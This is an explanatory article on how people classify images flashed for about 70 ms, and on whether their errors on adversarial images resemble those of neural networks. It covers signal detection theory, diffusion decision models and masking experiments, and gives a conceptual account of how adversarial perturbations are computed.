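# Classifying images seen for about 70 milliseconds: why people err, and whether their errors on adversarial images match those of machines

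## What the experiments show people and what they ask

Rapid image classification is a laboratory task in which a person sees a picture for a few hundredths of a second and then reports what was in it. Psychologists have long used it to study how much the visual system can do in one glance. Researchers also use it to compare human mistakes with those of artificial neural networks, the programs behind most automatic image recognition. In the best-known comparison, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered photographs to fool such networks, then showed the photographs to people for about 70 milliseconds (ms, thousandths of a second). The alterations also shifted people's answers.

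In each trial of that experiment, the observer sits in a dim room, 61 cm from a screen, with two fingers of the right hand on two buttons. The buttons stand for "cat" and "dog" in some sessions, and for "spider" and "snake" or "broccoli" and "cabbage" in others. The observer looks at a cross in the middle of the screen for between half a second and a second. A picture about 15 cm wide then replaces the cross for 63 ms (71 ms in some sessions), followed by ten random high-contrast patterns at 20 ms each. The observer presses a button and waits for the next cross. Thirty-eight people took part, and each completed between 140 and 950 trials.

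### Three different times

The observers whom Elsayed and colleagues call "time-limited" saw each image for only 63 or 71 ms, but they had much longer to answer. They could respond from the moment the image appeared until at least 2,200 ms after the flicker stopped, a total of almost two and a half seconds. Answering quickly gained them nothing, because the wait before the next trial was the same however fast they answered.

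Most of the processing needed to recognise a briefly shown picture happens after it has left the screen. Xie, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 31 people looking at pictures of 24 everyday objects, and trained a computer to work out from the recordings which object each person was seeing. The computer did no better than guessing until about 70 ms after the picture appeared, by which time a picture shown for 63 ms has already gone. *The power of the feed-forward sweep* (VanRullen, 2008), a review of fast recognition, reports that about 150 ms after a photograph appears, brain signals begin to reflect whether it contains the kind of thing the person is looking for. In a letter task from the same review, correct button presses began to outnumber mistaken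 ones at about 290 ms.

In ordinary viewing, the eyes rest on one spot, called a fixation, and then jump to another. Cronin, Hall and colleagues (2020), in *Eye Movements in Real-World Scene Photographs*, tracked the eyes of 100 students who looked at 100 photographs for 12 seconds each. The average fixation lasted 298 ms, near the top of the 200–300 ms range in earlier work. A 70 ms exposure is therefore a quarter to a third of one ordinary fixation. Flicker also replaces the picture before anything in it could draw the eyes to a second spot. The students' first eye movement came on average 285 ms after the photograph appeared. Even when people race to look at whichever of two scenes contains, say, an animal, VanRullen puts the quickest reliably correct movements at about 120 ms.

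Without a second look, people have less time to view the picture and also see less of its detail. Vision is sharp only in roughly the central 5° of the visual field, and the picture in the 2018 experiment spanned 14.2°. If the sharp zone is a disc 5° wide, it covers about a tenth of the picture's area. Someone looking freely would move their eyes to a puzzling ear or tail, but in this experiment whatever lay outside the centre stayed blurred.

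### Masks and streams

The flicker right after the picture is a backward mask, a pattern that interferes with further processing of the picture. Without a mask, the brain can keep processing the trace that the picture leaves behind, so a short exposure restricts the observer much less than it seems to. Researchers therefore usually report both the exposure duration and the stimulus onset asynchrony (SOA), which is the time from the start of the image to the start of the mask.

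When the mask follows at once, as it did in 2018, the two numbers are the same. With a gap between picture and mask they differ, and accuracy can change even when the picture is on the screen for the same time. Xie and colleagues left a gap of 17 ms on some trials and 600 ms on others. In the scalp-recording sessions, on trials where people had to answer, they were right about 79% of the time with the early mask and 87.5% with the late one.

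Some experiments have no separate mask. In rapid serial visual presentation (RSVP), which the psychologist Mary Potter introduced, pictures appear one after another in the same place, and each masks the one before. The observer might have to say whether any of them showed a picnic. If there are no blanks between the pictures, the SOA is the time each one stays on the screen.

### Two buttons, or two pictures

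In the cat-or-dog task, a two-label choice, the observer sees one image and must pick one of two labels, with no option for "neither" or "don't know". In a two-image choice, the observer sees two images and picks the one that better fits a label, such as the more cat-like of the pair. Elsayed and colleagues call their task a "two alternative forced choice", a term that stricter writers keep for designs with two stimuli. The two designs are open to different biases. Someone who presses "dog" whenever they are unsure will do well on dogs and badly on cats in a two-label choice, whatever they saw. That habit doesn't help them choose between left and right in a two-image choice, although a preference for the left-hand image could still distort the score.

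Chance level is the score expected from guessing. When each answer is equally likely to be right, it is one divided by the number of possible answers. With two labels it is 50%. With the 16 labels used in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), another experiment that showed a noise mask straight after the picture, it is 6.25%. A score of 60% would therefore be poor with two labels but respectable with 16.

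A forced choice also doesn't show whether people saw something or pressed a key only because they had to. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, partly separated the two by offering people a "cannot tell" option. The 2018 task had no such option, and by design some of its trials also lacked the correct answer. For example, an observer might be shown a picture of an aeroplane and have to choose between cat and dog.

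### How a network classifies, and how to make it fail

A network receives a picture as a grid of numbers from 0 to 255, which give the brightness of each pixel in each colour. Each of the network's layers combines the numbers from the layer before using adjustable weights, and the last layer produces a probability for each possible label. The network assigns the picture the label with the highest probability. During training, a program compares these probabilities with the correct labels for a large set of photographs and adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

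The networks in the 2018 experiment assigned probabilities to 1,000 labels, some as specific as "Chesapeake Bay retriever". To get a probability for "dog", Elsayed and colleagues summed the probabilities of the individual dog labels. The human task was different because observers chose only between "dog" and "cat", while the networks' probabilities were spread over all the labels.

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image computed to make a network misclassify it. The computation is possible because everything a network does is arithmetic. A program can work out, for each pixel, whether making it slightly brighter or slightly darker would raise the probability of a chosen label. It nudges every pixel in the helpful direction, recalculates, and repeats. In symbols, each step of the 2018 method was

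X(new) = clip[ X(old) − α · sign(∇J) ]

where X is the image, J is the negative logarithm of the probability that the networks jointly give the chosen label, and ∇J (the gradient) records how J responds to each pixel. Lowering J therefore raises that probability. The step size α was 2 brightness units. "Clip" pulls back any pixel that has moved too far from its original value.

The most that any pixel value may change, on the scale of 0 to 255, is called ε (epsilon). The 2018 experiment used ε = 32 for most of its altered pictures, about an eighth of the range, so a pixel that started at 100 could end up anywhere from 68 to 132. It used 40 for the pictures that matched neither label. These changes are large by the standards of the field. In the textbook example, where a network takes an altered photograph of a panda for a gibbon, the change is smaller than one unit on the scale.

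People can see a change of 32 if they look for it, which raises the question of whether such a picture still counts as adversarial. Borji describes the classical adversarial image as one that looks unchanged to a human observer. Elsayed and colleagues reject invisibility as part of the definition. They argue that changing a person's answer means changing what they perceive, so requiring invisibility would make adversarial examples for humans impossible by definition. They instead define an adversarial image as one designed to cause a mistake, meaning an answer that differs from the label people gave the unaltered picture. They chose ε so that someone with unlimited time would still call an altered picture of a cat a cat.

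All their perturbations were also targeted, meaning that each aimed at a particular wrong class, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat. An untargeted perturbation succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer. Targeting allows a sharper test on people because researchers can predict which mistake they should make. Almost any damage to a picture will produce more errors, but damage alone does not easily explain why people would call an aeroplane a dog more often when the perturbation aims at "dog" than when it aims at "cat".

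### One pass through the visual system, or several

Signals from the eye reach the back of the brain and pass through a series of visual areas. The early areas respond to simple features such as edges, and the later ones respond to whole objects. The first pass along this route is called the feedforward sweep. VanRullen estimates that it reaches areas selective for particular categories in 150 ms or less. Recurrent processing is activity that later areas send back to earlier ones, or that spreads sideways within an area. Xie and colleagues find its effects from about 100 ms after the picture appears, so the two overlap for part of the time. *Going in circles is the way forward* (2020) describes one possible use of recurrent processing, which is to refine a coarse first interpretation over several rounds while the input stays the same.

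Elsayed and colleagues gave two reasons for the short exposure in the 2018 experiment. First, it should leave the brain less time for recurrent processing and so make it work more like the networks, which make a single pass from image to label. The visual cortex has many times more feedback connections than feedforward ones. Second, people given a long look hardly ever confuse cats with dogs, so a small push towards "dog" would not show in their scores. After 63 ms they make mistakes even on unaltered pictures, which makes a small effect easier to detect. The second reason holds even if the first is wrong about the brain.

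### The question

Suppose a network labels an altered picture of a spider "snake", and a person who saw the same picture for 63 ms also presses "snake". We can't tell from the button press alone whether they failed in the same way. The perturbation may have added something snake-like that both picked up. But the person may also have seen an unclear dark shape and guessed, and half of all such guesses between two buttons will agree with the network. Or the person may have caught a hint of a snake that a second look would have corrected, and a single-pass network doesn't get a second look.

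Before any program could recognise objects, the human brain was evidence that a physical mechanism could do it. Elsayed and colleagues extend this reasoning to adversarial images. If people resist them, a mechanism for resisting them exists and engineers can hope to build one. If people do not, security research might do better to accept that the recognition component will sometimes fail and make the surrounding system safe anyway.

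Several researchers think people clearly do resist adversarial images. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) grants that extreme rotation, scaling or blur can defeat human vision, but holds that it is still much more robust than current systems. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) calls human adversarial vulnerability a "myth". It accepts that people misjudge hard or ambiguous pictures and visual illusions, but doesn't count any of these as adversarial images in the proper sense. There is also direct evidence that people cope better with other kinds of image damage. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), people's accuracy fell gradually as geometric patterns laid over photographs became more opaque, while the networks' accuracy fell more steeply. But one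 network nearly matched the human scores after training on such patterns, so a gap like this need not come from a mechanism that only brains have.

If only people with a 63 ms glimpse err, humans may still be proof that robust recognition is possible, but only when they get more than a first glance. Elsayed and colleagues point out a gap in this reasoning, which is that nobody can compute a gradient through a human brain, so they built every perturbation in their experiment against networks and then tried it on people. Someone who takes a long look and is not fooled may be robust, or may be facing an attack designed for a different kind of system.

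## How a choice between two labels turns weak evidence into errors

Someone who presses "dog" after a 63 ms glimpse of a cat may have mistaken it for a dog, guessed or hit the wrong key. Psychologists usually tell these causes apart with signal detection theory, which took its modern form in the early 1950s and describes how people turn noisy evidence into an answer.

Its root idea dates to 1860, when Gustav Fechner proposed that a sensation varies at random even when its cause stays the same, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Someone who repeatedly compares an 18-gram weight with a 20-gram one will sometimes feel that the lighter weight is heavier, and will say so. They are wrong but not guessing, because they report what they felt. If the same is true of pictures, some people who call a cat a dog after a glimpse did have a dog-like impression.

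### Evidence, criterion and sensitivity

Suppose each glimpse gives the observer one number measuring how much more the picture looked like a dog than like a cat. Dogs give higher numbers on average, but the number varies between dogs and between glimpses of the same dog, so the numbers for dogs and cats overlap. The observer answers "dog" whenever the number exceeds a cut-off called the criterion.

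Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the dog average and the cat average, measured in standard deviations of the noise. With zero placed midway between the two, dogs average +d′/2 and cats −d′/2. An unbiased observer puts the criterion at zero. They get a dog right unless noise drags the number below zero, and a cat right unless noise lifts it above. If the noise follows the normal (bell-shaped) curve with the same spread for both classes, then

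accuracy in an unbiased two-label choice = Φ(d′/2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point x standard deviations above its mean. With d′ = 0 this gives 50%, and with d′ = 2 it gives 84%.

A two-image choice needs a different formula. The observer now has two numbers, one from each picture, and picks the picture with the higher one as the dog. The difference between the two numbers averages d′. Each number brings its own noise, so the variance of the difference is twice as large and its standard deviation is √2. Hence

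accuracy in an unbiased two-image choice = Φ(d′/√2)

The same sensitivity therefore gives a higher score when people compare two pictures:

| d′ | Two-label choice | Two-image choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 69% | 76% |
| 1.5 | 77% | 86% |
| 2 | 84% | 92% |
| 4 | 97.7% | 99.8% |

Writers use "two-alternative forced choice" both for choosing between two labels for one image and for choosing between two images, so readers can easily apply the wrong formula. A score of 77.3% in a two-label choice means a d′ of 1.5. A reader who uses the two-image formula instead will get 1.06 and conclude that people saw much less than they did. Similarly, if one experiment showed two pictures at a time and another showed one, scores of 86% in the first and 77% in the second don't show that the first used easier pictures.

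Even the right formula converts only approximately between designs. Langley (2006) reports in *d' is not appropriate for contrasting yes-no and forced-choice recognition* that experiments on detecting a faint signal support the √2 advantage, but that it sometimes fails when people must discriminate between two kinds of thing. Telling cats from dogs is a discrimination task.

### Why a short exposure reveals a small push

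A perturbation might shift the evidence by 0.3 standard deviations towards the wrong label. People who get a long look might have a d′ of 4 and score 97.7% on unaltered pictures. The perturbation would move the average picture from 2 standard deviations on the correct side of the criterion to 1.7, lowering their accuracy by about 2 points, to 95.5%. After a short exposure, d′ might be 1.5, and the same perturbation would lower accuracy by about 10 points, from 77.3% to 67.4%.

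The difference comes from how many pictures lie close to the criterion. At a d′ of 4 almost none do, so a small push carries few across, whereas at a d′ of 1.5 many do. For the drop to be twice its standard error, an experimenter would need about 550 trials with altered pictures and 550 with unaltered ones at a d′ of 4, but only about 160 of each at 1.5.

So a bigger drop in accuracy after a short exposure doesn't by itself show that a short exposure makes people more susceptible, because the evidence shifted by the same amount in both cases. Testing whether a longer look reduces that shift requires measuring it directly, which is hard when scores are nearly perfect. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains that a score of 100% converts to an infinite d′. Researchers therefore commonly replace it with a slightly lower score, counting 25 correct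 out of 25 as 24.5. An observer who correctly labels all 25 cats and all 25 dogs then gets a d′ of 4.1, which reflects the number of trials as much as the observer's eyesight.

The fall in accuracy from 77.3% to 67.4% also has more than one possible cause. Accuracy would fall by the same amount if the perturbation left the average evidence for each label unchanged but made the noise two-thirds larger. Ordinary damage to a picture could add that noise without making a cat look any more like a dog.

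The trials without a correct answer in the 2018 experiment help to separate these possibilities, because their pictures fit neither label. Suppose that an unaltered picture of an aeroplane gives evidence that averages zero on the scale from cat to dog, so that people press each button half the time. Extra noise leaves the split at 50%. A push of 0.3 towards "dog" raises the share of "dog" responses to 62%, and an equal push towards "cat" lowers it to 38%. About 35 trials of each kind are enough to make this 24-point gap twice its standard error. Real aeroplanes need not start at exactly 50%, since some may look slightly more like a dog than a cat, but comparing opposite pushes on the same pictures accounts for this.

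With this design, the result is weak evidence of what people saw. People might press "dog" 62% of the time for an aeroplane only because it looks a little less like a cat than it did before, even if it doesn't look like a dog to any of them.

### Bias

The observer may also put the criterion somewhere other than the midpoint. Suppose d′ is 1.5 and the observer shifts the criterion by 0.3 to say "dog" more readily. They get 85% of the dogs right and 67% of the cats. Average accuracy barely drops, from 77.3% to 76.3%, so an experimenter who looked only at the average would miss the bias.

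Stanislaw and Todorov give the formulas that recover both quantities. Let H be the share of dogs that the observer calls "dog" (the hit rate), F the share of cats that they call "dog" (the false-alarm rate), and z the function that undoes Φ. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

where c is the distance of the criterion from the midpoint. In the example H is 0.853 and F is 0.326, which gives a d′ of 1.5 and a c of −0.3. The negative sign means a leaning towards "dog".

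A strong bias towards one answer lowers average accuracy. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares two imaginary people who have studied some faces and must say which faces in a test are old and which are new. The first gets 84% of both kinds right. The second leans towards answering "old", and so gets 98% of the old faces right but only 50% of the new ones, for an average of 74%. Both have a d′ of 2, which means their memories are equally good despite the 10-point difference in their averages.

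With adversarial images, a bias towards one label can have the same effect on accuracy as a perturbation. In the examples above, the biased observer and the observer facing a perturbation both get 67.4% of the cats right, so an experimenter who showed only altered cats could not tell which had happened. Including unaltered pictures in the same session helps, and so does including dogs, because a bias towards "dog" raises the score on dogs while it lowers the score on cats. Shuffling the trials also helps, because observers can decide in advance to say "dog" more often but can't adjust that bias to each perturbation if they don't know which label it is aimed at. They might still adopt a rule such as "if it looks grainy, say dog", but if perturbations aimed at either label look equally grainy, the rule would raise "dog" answers equally for both.

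Short exposures make bias more likely because they leave people unsure. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* describes a tendency to favour one label as especially common in difficult tasks. People's previous answers can also sway the next one. *The Role of Response Bias in Perceptual Learning* describes an experiment on detecting faint light in which people whose accuracy was near chance repeated the same answer in longer runs than independent answers would produce. In another experiment, which used two intervals, observers tended to switch to the other interval after a correct answer. Designs with two stimuli can therefore also be biased, and *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds (d′)* shows how preferring one of two intervals inflates the score on that interval.

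### Guesses and lapses

In the account so far, every glimpse gives some evidence, however weak. A rival account is that people see enough to classify the image on some trials and nothing useful on the rest. Someone who sees enough on 60% of trials and guesses on the other 40% will get half the guesses right, and so score 60 + 20 = 80%.

An observer with a d′ of about 1.7 who never guesses blindly also scores 80%. In the first account, every error is a blind guess, while in the second, every error happens because the picture looked more like the wrong animal. Only the second kind of error is a mistake about what the picture showed, as when a network labels a cat "dog".

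Experimenters can test whether every response is a guess. A guess doesn't depend on the picture, so if people saw nothing useful in an altered aeroplane, they would press "dog" equally often whichever of the two labels the perturbation favoured. A reliable difference between the two rates means that at least some presses depended on something in the image, though most could still have been guesses.

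The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that people can grade their certainty finely, which fits evidence that comes in degrees better than evidence that is either present or absent. This counts against the strict version of the guessing account. A mixture of the two accounts, in which evidence comes in degrees but is sometimes close to zero, remains plausible for a picture shown for 63 ms.

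A lapse is a trial on which the answer doesn't depend on the image because the observer was inattentive or pressed the wrong key. If 5% of trials are lapses and half of those happen to be correct, the guesser's 80% becomes 78.5%. Nobody with that lapse rate can average more than 97.5%, however long they look. An observer with a d′ of 4 would score 95.3% instead of 97.7%, which is about the same loss as the perturbation caused. With long exposures, a few lapses can therefore look like an adversarial effect unless the experimenter measures the lapse rate on unaltered images.

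### Too little evidence or too hasty an answer

Signal detection theory does not include response time, so it describes a person who answers at once and a person who thinks for two seconds in the same way if they make the same errors. *The Diffusion Decision Model* (Ratcliff and McKoon, 2008) reviews a theory of fast two-choice decisions that does include time, which makes it possible to distinguish people who had poor evidence from people who stopped gathering evidence too soon.

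In the diffusion model the observer keeps a running total of evidence. The total starts at a point z between two boundaries, 0 and a. If it reaches a, the observer answers "dog", and if it reaches 0, "cat". In *Semantic influences on object detection*, which applies the model to seeing objects, the change in the total y over a very short time dt is

dy = v dt + dn

The drift rate v is the average speed at which evidence builds up towards one answer, and dn is random noise with variance s² dt. A clear picture gives a high drift rate. *Cognitive Control of Working Memory* calls v the analogue of d′. The model also includes a non-decision time, T_er, for taking in the stimulus and moving the finger.

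When the total starts midway between the boundaries and v is the same on every trial,

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−av/s²))

where v is the drift towards the correct answer, a is the distance between the boundaries, and s sets the size of the noise. If av/s² is 1.2, accuracy is 77%. Halving the drift rate brings it down to 65%, and so does halving the distance between the boundaries. Accuracy alone therefore can't show whether a person had half the evidence or demanded half as much before answering.

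Response times can help distinguish haste from poor evidence. In this simple version of the model, the average decision time equals the average net distance that the total travels, a × (accuracy − ½), divided by the drift rate, v. Halving the boundary distance cuts the decision time by almost three quarters, while halving the drift rate lengthens it by about 8%. Hasty people therefore answer quickly, whether right or wrong, and people with poor evidence are, if anything, slow.

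Ratcliff and McKoon checked that real decisions behave this way. Students watched a patch of dots, some drifting left or right and the rest jumping about at random, and pressed a key to report the direction of the drift. In one experiment, as the share of drifting dots increased from 5% to 50%, accuracy rose from 58% to 94% and average response time fell from about 660 to 550 ms. The researchers could fit both changes by varying only the model's drift rate.

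In a second experiment, 14 students had to respond as fast as possible in some blocks and as accurately as possible in others. The accuracy instruction raised their scores by 0 to 6 percentage points and lengthened median response times by 120 to 200 ms. To account for this speed–accuracy trade-off, Ratcliff and McKoon needed to change only the boundary distance, from 0.109 under the speed instruction to 0.152 under the accuracy instruction. The drift rates stayed the same, which means that observers who hurried got evidence of the same quality but responded after accumulating less of it.

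The model can also represent bias, as a shift in the starting point. When Ratcliff and McKoon told 17 students that the same direction would be correct on 75% of the trials in a block, the starting point moved from halfway between the boundaries to about a third of the way from the boundary for the expected answer. People who expect more dogs than cats would in effect start each trial closer to "dog".

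This may not carry over directly to briefly shown pictures. The dots kept moving until the student pressed a key, so waiting brought in new evidence, whereas a picture shown for 63 ms provides none after it disappears. The evidence might rise while the picture is visible and fade once the mask appears, leaving a slow observer with less and less to use.

Ratcliff and Rouder (2000), in *A diffusion model account of masking in two-choice letter identification*, tested that expectation by showing people letters followed by a mask and varying the SOA so that accuracy ran from near chance to near perfect. People answered in their own time in one experiment and to a deadline in the other. Ratcliff and Rouder then fitted two versions of the diffusion model. In one, the drift rate rose with the letter and fell with the mask. In the other, it stayed constant throughout the decision, at a level set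 by all the information gathered between the start of the letter and the start of the mask. Only the constant version fitted the data well.

In this account, the mask determines the quality of the evidence, and the observer uses that evidence until they decide. Smith and Ratcliff (2025) propose that the evidence doesn't fade because the decision draws on a stable copy of the stimulus in visual working memory (the short-term store for things just seen), and that this copy outlasts the trace that the mask disrupts. Letters and simple patterns are far less varied than photographs of animals, so how well the account applies to cats and dogs is an open question.

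If it does carry over, extra time helps with some errors and not with others. It averages out noise that enters during the decision, but it can't correct a poor copy of the image. Ratcliff and McKoon allow the drift rate to vary from trial to trial, and on some trials it favors the wrong answer, so waiting makes an error more likely. For their hardest dot displays, the fitted drift rate averaged 0.042 with a standard deviation of 0.122. By those figures, it would favor the wrong answer on about 37% of trials, and an observer with unlimited time would still get only about 63% right, compared with the 58% the students got.

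Attention also affects the quality of the copy. Smith, Ratcliff and Wolfgang (2004), in *Attention orienting and the time course of perceptual decisions*, had people judge the orientation of small striped patches, sometimes with a cue that drew attention to the right place. The cue made people faster whether or not a mask followed the patch, but it improved their sensitivity only when one did. Someone attending to the wrong part of a masked picture can't make up for it afterwards.

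The "time-limited" observers of 2018 had no reason to hurry, so their errors seem more likely to have come from poor evidence than from haste. They may still have been hasty, because each person chooses how much evidence to wait for, and someone facing hundreds of similar trials may choose to wait for little.

### What two buttons leave out

Suppose people see 100 altered cats and press "dog" for 33 of them. Several explanations could fit that count. Those 33 pictures may have looked like dogs. Or people may have seen nothing useful in 66 of the pictures and guessed wrong on half of them. Some of the pictures may even have looked like rabbits, but people still had to choose "cat" or "dog".

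Asking people how sure they are recovers some of the information lost in a choice between two labels. In a rating task, the observer might answer on a six-point scale from "definitely cat" to "definitely dog". The researcher can then place the dividing line between any two neighbouring ratings and calculate a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for each placement, so six ratings give five pairs of rates instead of one. As Stanislaw and Todorov explain, these pairs can be used to check whether the evidence is equally noisy for both classes. The simple formula for d′ assumes that it is, which can't be tested with a single pair. The check is useful with adversarial images because a perturbation might change the noise in the evidence as well as its average.

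Asking people to make a choice can also affect how they rate what they saw. In the experiment reported in *Unconscious categorization of sub-millisecond complex images*, people saw pictures for less than a thousandth of a second. In the first phase they only rated what they had seen, and in the second they also made a choice that could be right or wrong. Their ratings tracked the visibility of the pictures less sharply in the second phase. The researchers suggest that making the choice interfered with the rating, but practice or tiredness could also have played a part, since one phase followed the other.

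Free report, in which people say or type whatever they saw, is the most direct way to find out whether an altered cat looks like a dog, like a third animal such as a rabbit, or like nothing in particular. However, someone has to decide whether "fox", "wolf" or "something furry" counts as "dog", and chance level is no longer a simple fraction.

A "neither" or "cannot tell" button, like the one Borji offered, spares unsure people from having to guess. *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* notes that the usual two-button format requires them to do so. But with the extra button, the observer has to set two criteria instead of one. An observer with a d′ of 1.5 who answers "cannot tell" whenever the evidence lies within half a standard deviation of the midpoint will use that button on 30% of trials. If they narrow the band to a quarter of a standard deviation,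 they will use it on 15%, although they see exactly as much as before. A person who often answers "cannot tell" may therefore have seen little, or may just be cautious.

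## How accurately people recognise pictures seen for 13 to 100 milliseconds

People can recognise a good deal in a photograph shown for much less than 70 ms, if no mask follows it. In *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996) flashed photographs for 20 ms and asked people to respond only if they saw an animal. Participants were right 94% of the time and typically responded in under half a second, even though they had never seen the photographs before. The result shows that a 20 ms flash supplies enough detail to find an animal. It doesn't show that 20 ms of processing is enough, because without a mask people could keep processing each photograph after it disappeared.

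### Animals followed by a mask

Bacon-Macé, Macé and colleagues (2005), in *The time course of visual processing*, added a strong mask and varied the SOA to limit processing as well as exposure. Sixteen people looked at greyscale photographs, half of which contained an animal. The animals ranged from insects to mammals and could be any size and anywhere in the picture. Each photograph was shown for about 6 ms, a single frame of a fast monitor. The mask started 6 to 106 ms after the photograph appeared. It consisted of eight high-contrast patterns lasting 100 ms in all, similar to the flicker in the 2018 experiment. Participants held down a button and let go within a second if they saw an animal.

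When the mask appeared 6 ms after the picture (an SOA of 6 ms), people were right 51.9% of the time, no better than guessing, but at 12 ms they beat chance. They scored 85.6% at 44 ms and 91.4% at 106 ms, though their scores at 44, 81 and 106 ms did not differ reliably. The 91.4% is close to the 93% that people averaged in an earlier version of the task, which showed greyscale photographs for 20 ms with no mask.

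The photographs were on the screen for 6 ms in every condition, so the whole rise from 52% to 91% came from delaying the mask. The SOAs used in 2018, 63 and 71 ms, fall in the range where accuracy changes little with further delay. People looking for animals under those conditions would probably be right almost 90% of the time.

In the experiment by Bacon-Macé and colleagues, most of the extra errors at short SOAs were missed animals, because people who had seen nothing useful mostly kept the button down, which counted as "no animal". Participants had been asked to let go of the button, which reported an animal, on about half the trials. At an SOA of 6 ms they let go on only 22%, about as often as on trials with a mask and no photograph (20%). Combined with their accuracy, this works out at 24% of the animals and 20% of the other pictures. As the SOA increased, they let go for far more of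 the animals, while their false reports of animals changed little. The cat-or-dog task has no default answer, so errors there can include blind guesses.

Participants also responded up to 54 ms more slowly at SOAs below 44 ms. The diffusion model predicts such slowing when evidence is poor, so haste is unlikely to explain their lower scores. Participants often said afterwards that they had released the button without clearly understanding the photograph.

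Participants may not always have needed to understand the picture. Bacon-Macé and colleagues point out that a simple calculation on the directions and coarseness of a photograph's edges can sort some broad classes of scene with over 80% accuracy, without picking out any object. They doubt that such a shortcut could produce scores above 90%, but concede that their participants could have used one.

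### A named picture in a stream

In the animal task, people looked for the same thing hundreds of times and knew what it was before each photograph appeared. Potter, Wyble and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting meaning in RSVP at 13 ms per picture*, changed the target on every trial. They showed 32 people streams of six colour photographs with no gaps between them, at 13, 27, 53 or 80 ms per picture. Participants had to say whether any picture matched a short name such as "swan", "traffic jam" or "bear catching fish". Half read the name just before the stream. The other half read it 200 ms after the stream ended, so they had to rely on memory.

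Other photographs always came before and after the target. No participant had seen any of the photographs before. When the target had appeared, participants also had to choose between two photographs that both fitted its name, such as two different traffic jams.

Both groups did better than chance at every exposure, including 13 ms. Calculated from the published test statistics, the average d′ at 13 ms was about 0.7 for people who read the name first and 1.1 for those who read it afterwards. An unbiased observer with those scores would be correct on 64% and 71% of trials. Another 32 people did the same task with streams of 12 pictures. At 13 ms, their d′ was about 0.5 with the name first and 0.4 with the name last, or roughly 60% correct.

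Reading the name in advance helped a lot at 80 ms with six pictures, but not at all at 13 ms, even though Potter and colleagues had expected that people might need this preparation at the fastest speed. Performance declined gradually as the viewing time got shorter, without the sudden drop below 50 ms that some theories of conscious vision predict.

After correctly reporting a target in a six-picture stream, people picked the right one of two matching photographs 73% of the time. After missing it, they scored 52%, which is close to guessing. With 12 pictures, the figures were 67% and 52%. People who detected a target therefore often remembered something about that particular picture, while those who missed it seem to have remembered almost nothing.

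The exact values of d′ may be unreliable. In the first experiment, each person had only ten trials without a target at each exposure, so one extra false "yes" raised their false-alarm rate by ten percentage points. In the second, they apparently had six. In the first experiment, the group that read the name afterwards also had a lower d′ at 27 ms (about 0.7) than at 13 ms. A longer look is unlikely to have made them worse, so chance probably made the 13 ms figure somewhat too high. The researchers also had to discard 22% of the target trials in one group and 10% in the other because of faulty screen timing. In the second experiment, they lost fewer than 1% and people still beat chance at 13 ms, so timing errors are unlikely to explain the result.

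### The dispute over 13 ms

A more serious objection is that photographs may make poor masks. Many contain a stretch of plain sky or wall, which may do little to disrupt the part of the target it follows. The visual system could then go on using that part for another 200 or 300 ms.

A second team tested this in four experiments with 16 people each, using six-item streams and the same four exposures. In the first, all six items were photographs, as before. The other three each showed one photograph among five patterns, which were cloudy random noise, overlapping coloured squares or densely packed coloured lines. Participants read the name, such as "golf course", both before and after the stream. The table shows the conditions in which their d′ was reliably above zero.

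| Items around the target | 13 ms | 27 ms | 53 ms | 80 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other photographs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Random noise | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coloured squares | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coloured lines | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The team replicated the original finding when the masks were photographs, but not when they were lines. A small experiment can easily miss a weak effect, so the team also calculated how strongly the data favoured a d′ of zero. With line masks, the odds in favour of zero were about 12 to 1 at 13 ms and 5 to 1 at 27 ms. With square masks at 13 ms, they were only 1.6 to 1, too low to settle whether d′ was zero.

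The streams also differed in difficulty for a reason unrelated to masking. Participants had only one photograph to compare with the name when the other items were patterns, but six when every item was a photograph. This may help to explain why d′ at 80 ms was about 1.2 higher with lines than with photographs, although the team suggests instead that photographs interfere more with later stages of recognition. At 27 ms, d′ was about 0.6 lower with lines, even though the task should have been easier. Weak masking is therefore a convincing explanation for at least some of the success at 13 and 27 ms.

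Bacon-Macé and colleagues had already found that accuracy depends on the patterns in the mask. In a control experiment, ten people looked for animals in pictures followed by different masks, at SOAs of 6 and 12 ms. Accuracy fell to chance with a single fine pattern, or with two different patterns in a row, whichever came first. With a single coarser pattern, people could score above 70%. Without a description of the mask, it is therefore hard to judge from an exposure or SOA how long the visual system had to work.

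People can see something useful in 27 ms even when the mask is strong. The animal task used a strong mask, and accuracy rose quickly above chance between 12 and 44 ms. Its participants had to make one broad distinction, while those in the line-mask experiment had to tell a golf course from 36 other kinds of scene, with a mask both before and after the target. There may be no single shortest exposure for recognition.

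Broers, Potter and Nieuwenstein (2018), in *Enhanced recognition of memorable pictures in ultra-fast RSVP*, again found recognition above chance at 13 ms. But they again used photographs as masks, so the objection still applies. Participants also saw a test picture instead of a name, so they could have recognised it by its colours or layout without having understood what it showed.

Their main finding was that people recognised memorable photographs better than forgettable ones. From a collection of 2,222, they chose the 136 that people in earlier research had remembered best and the 136 remembered worst. The first group included many people and indoor scenes, and the second more landscapes and large open spaces. Sixteen participants saw streams of pictures shown for 13 to 80 ms each. Their d′ was higher for the memorable pictures, by about 0.4 at 13 ms and 1.3 at 80 ms. They did no better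 on the forgettable pictures at 80 ms than at 13 ms, and in a second experiment with longer exposures, scores on these pictures began to improve only beyond 120 ms. At around 70 ms, the choice of photographs can therefore affect recognition more than changing the exposure by tens of milliseconds.

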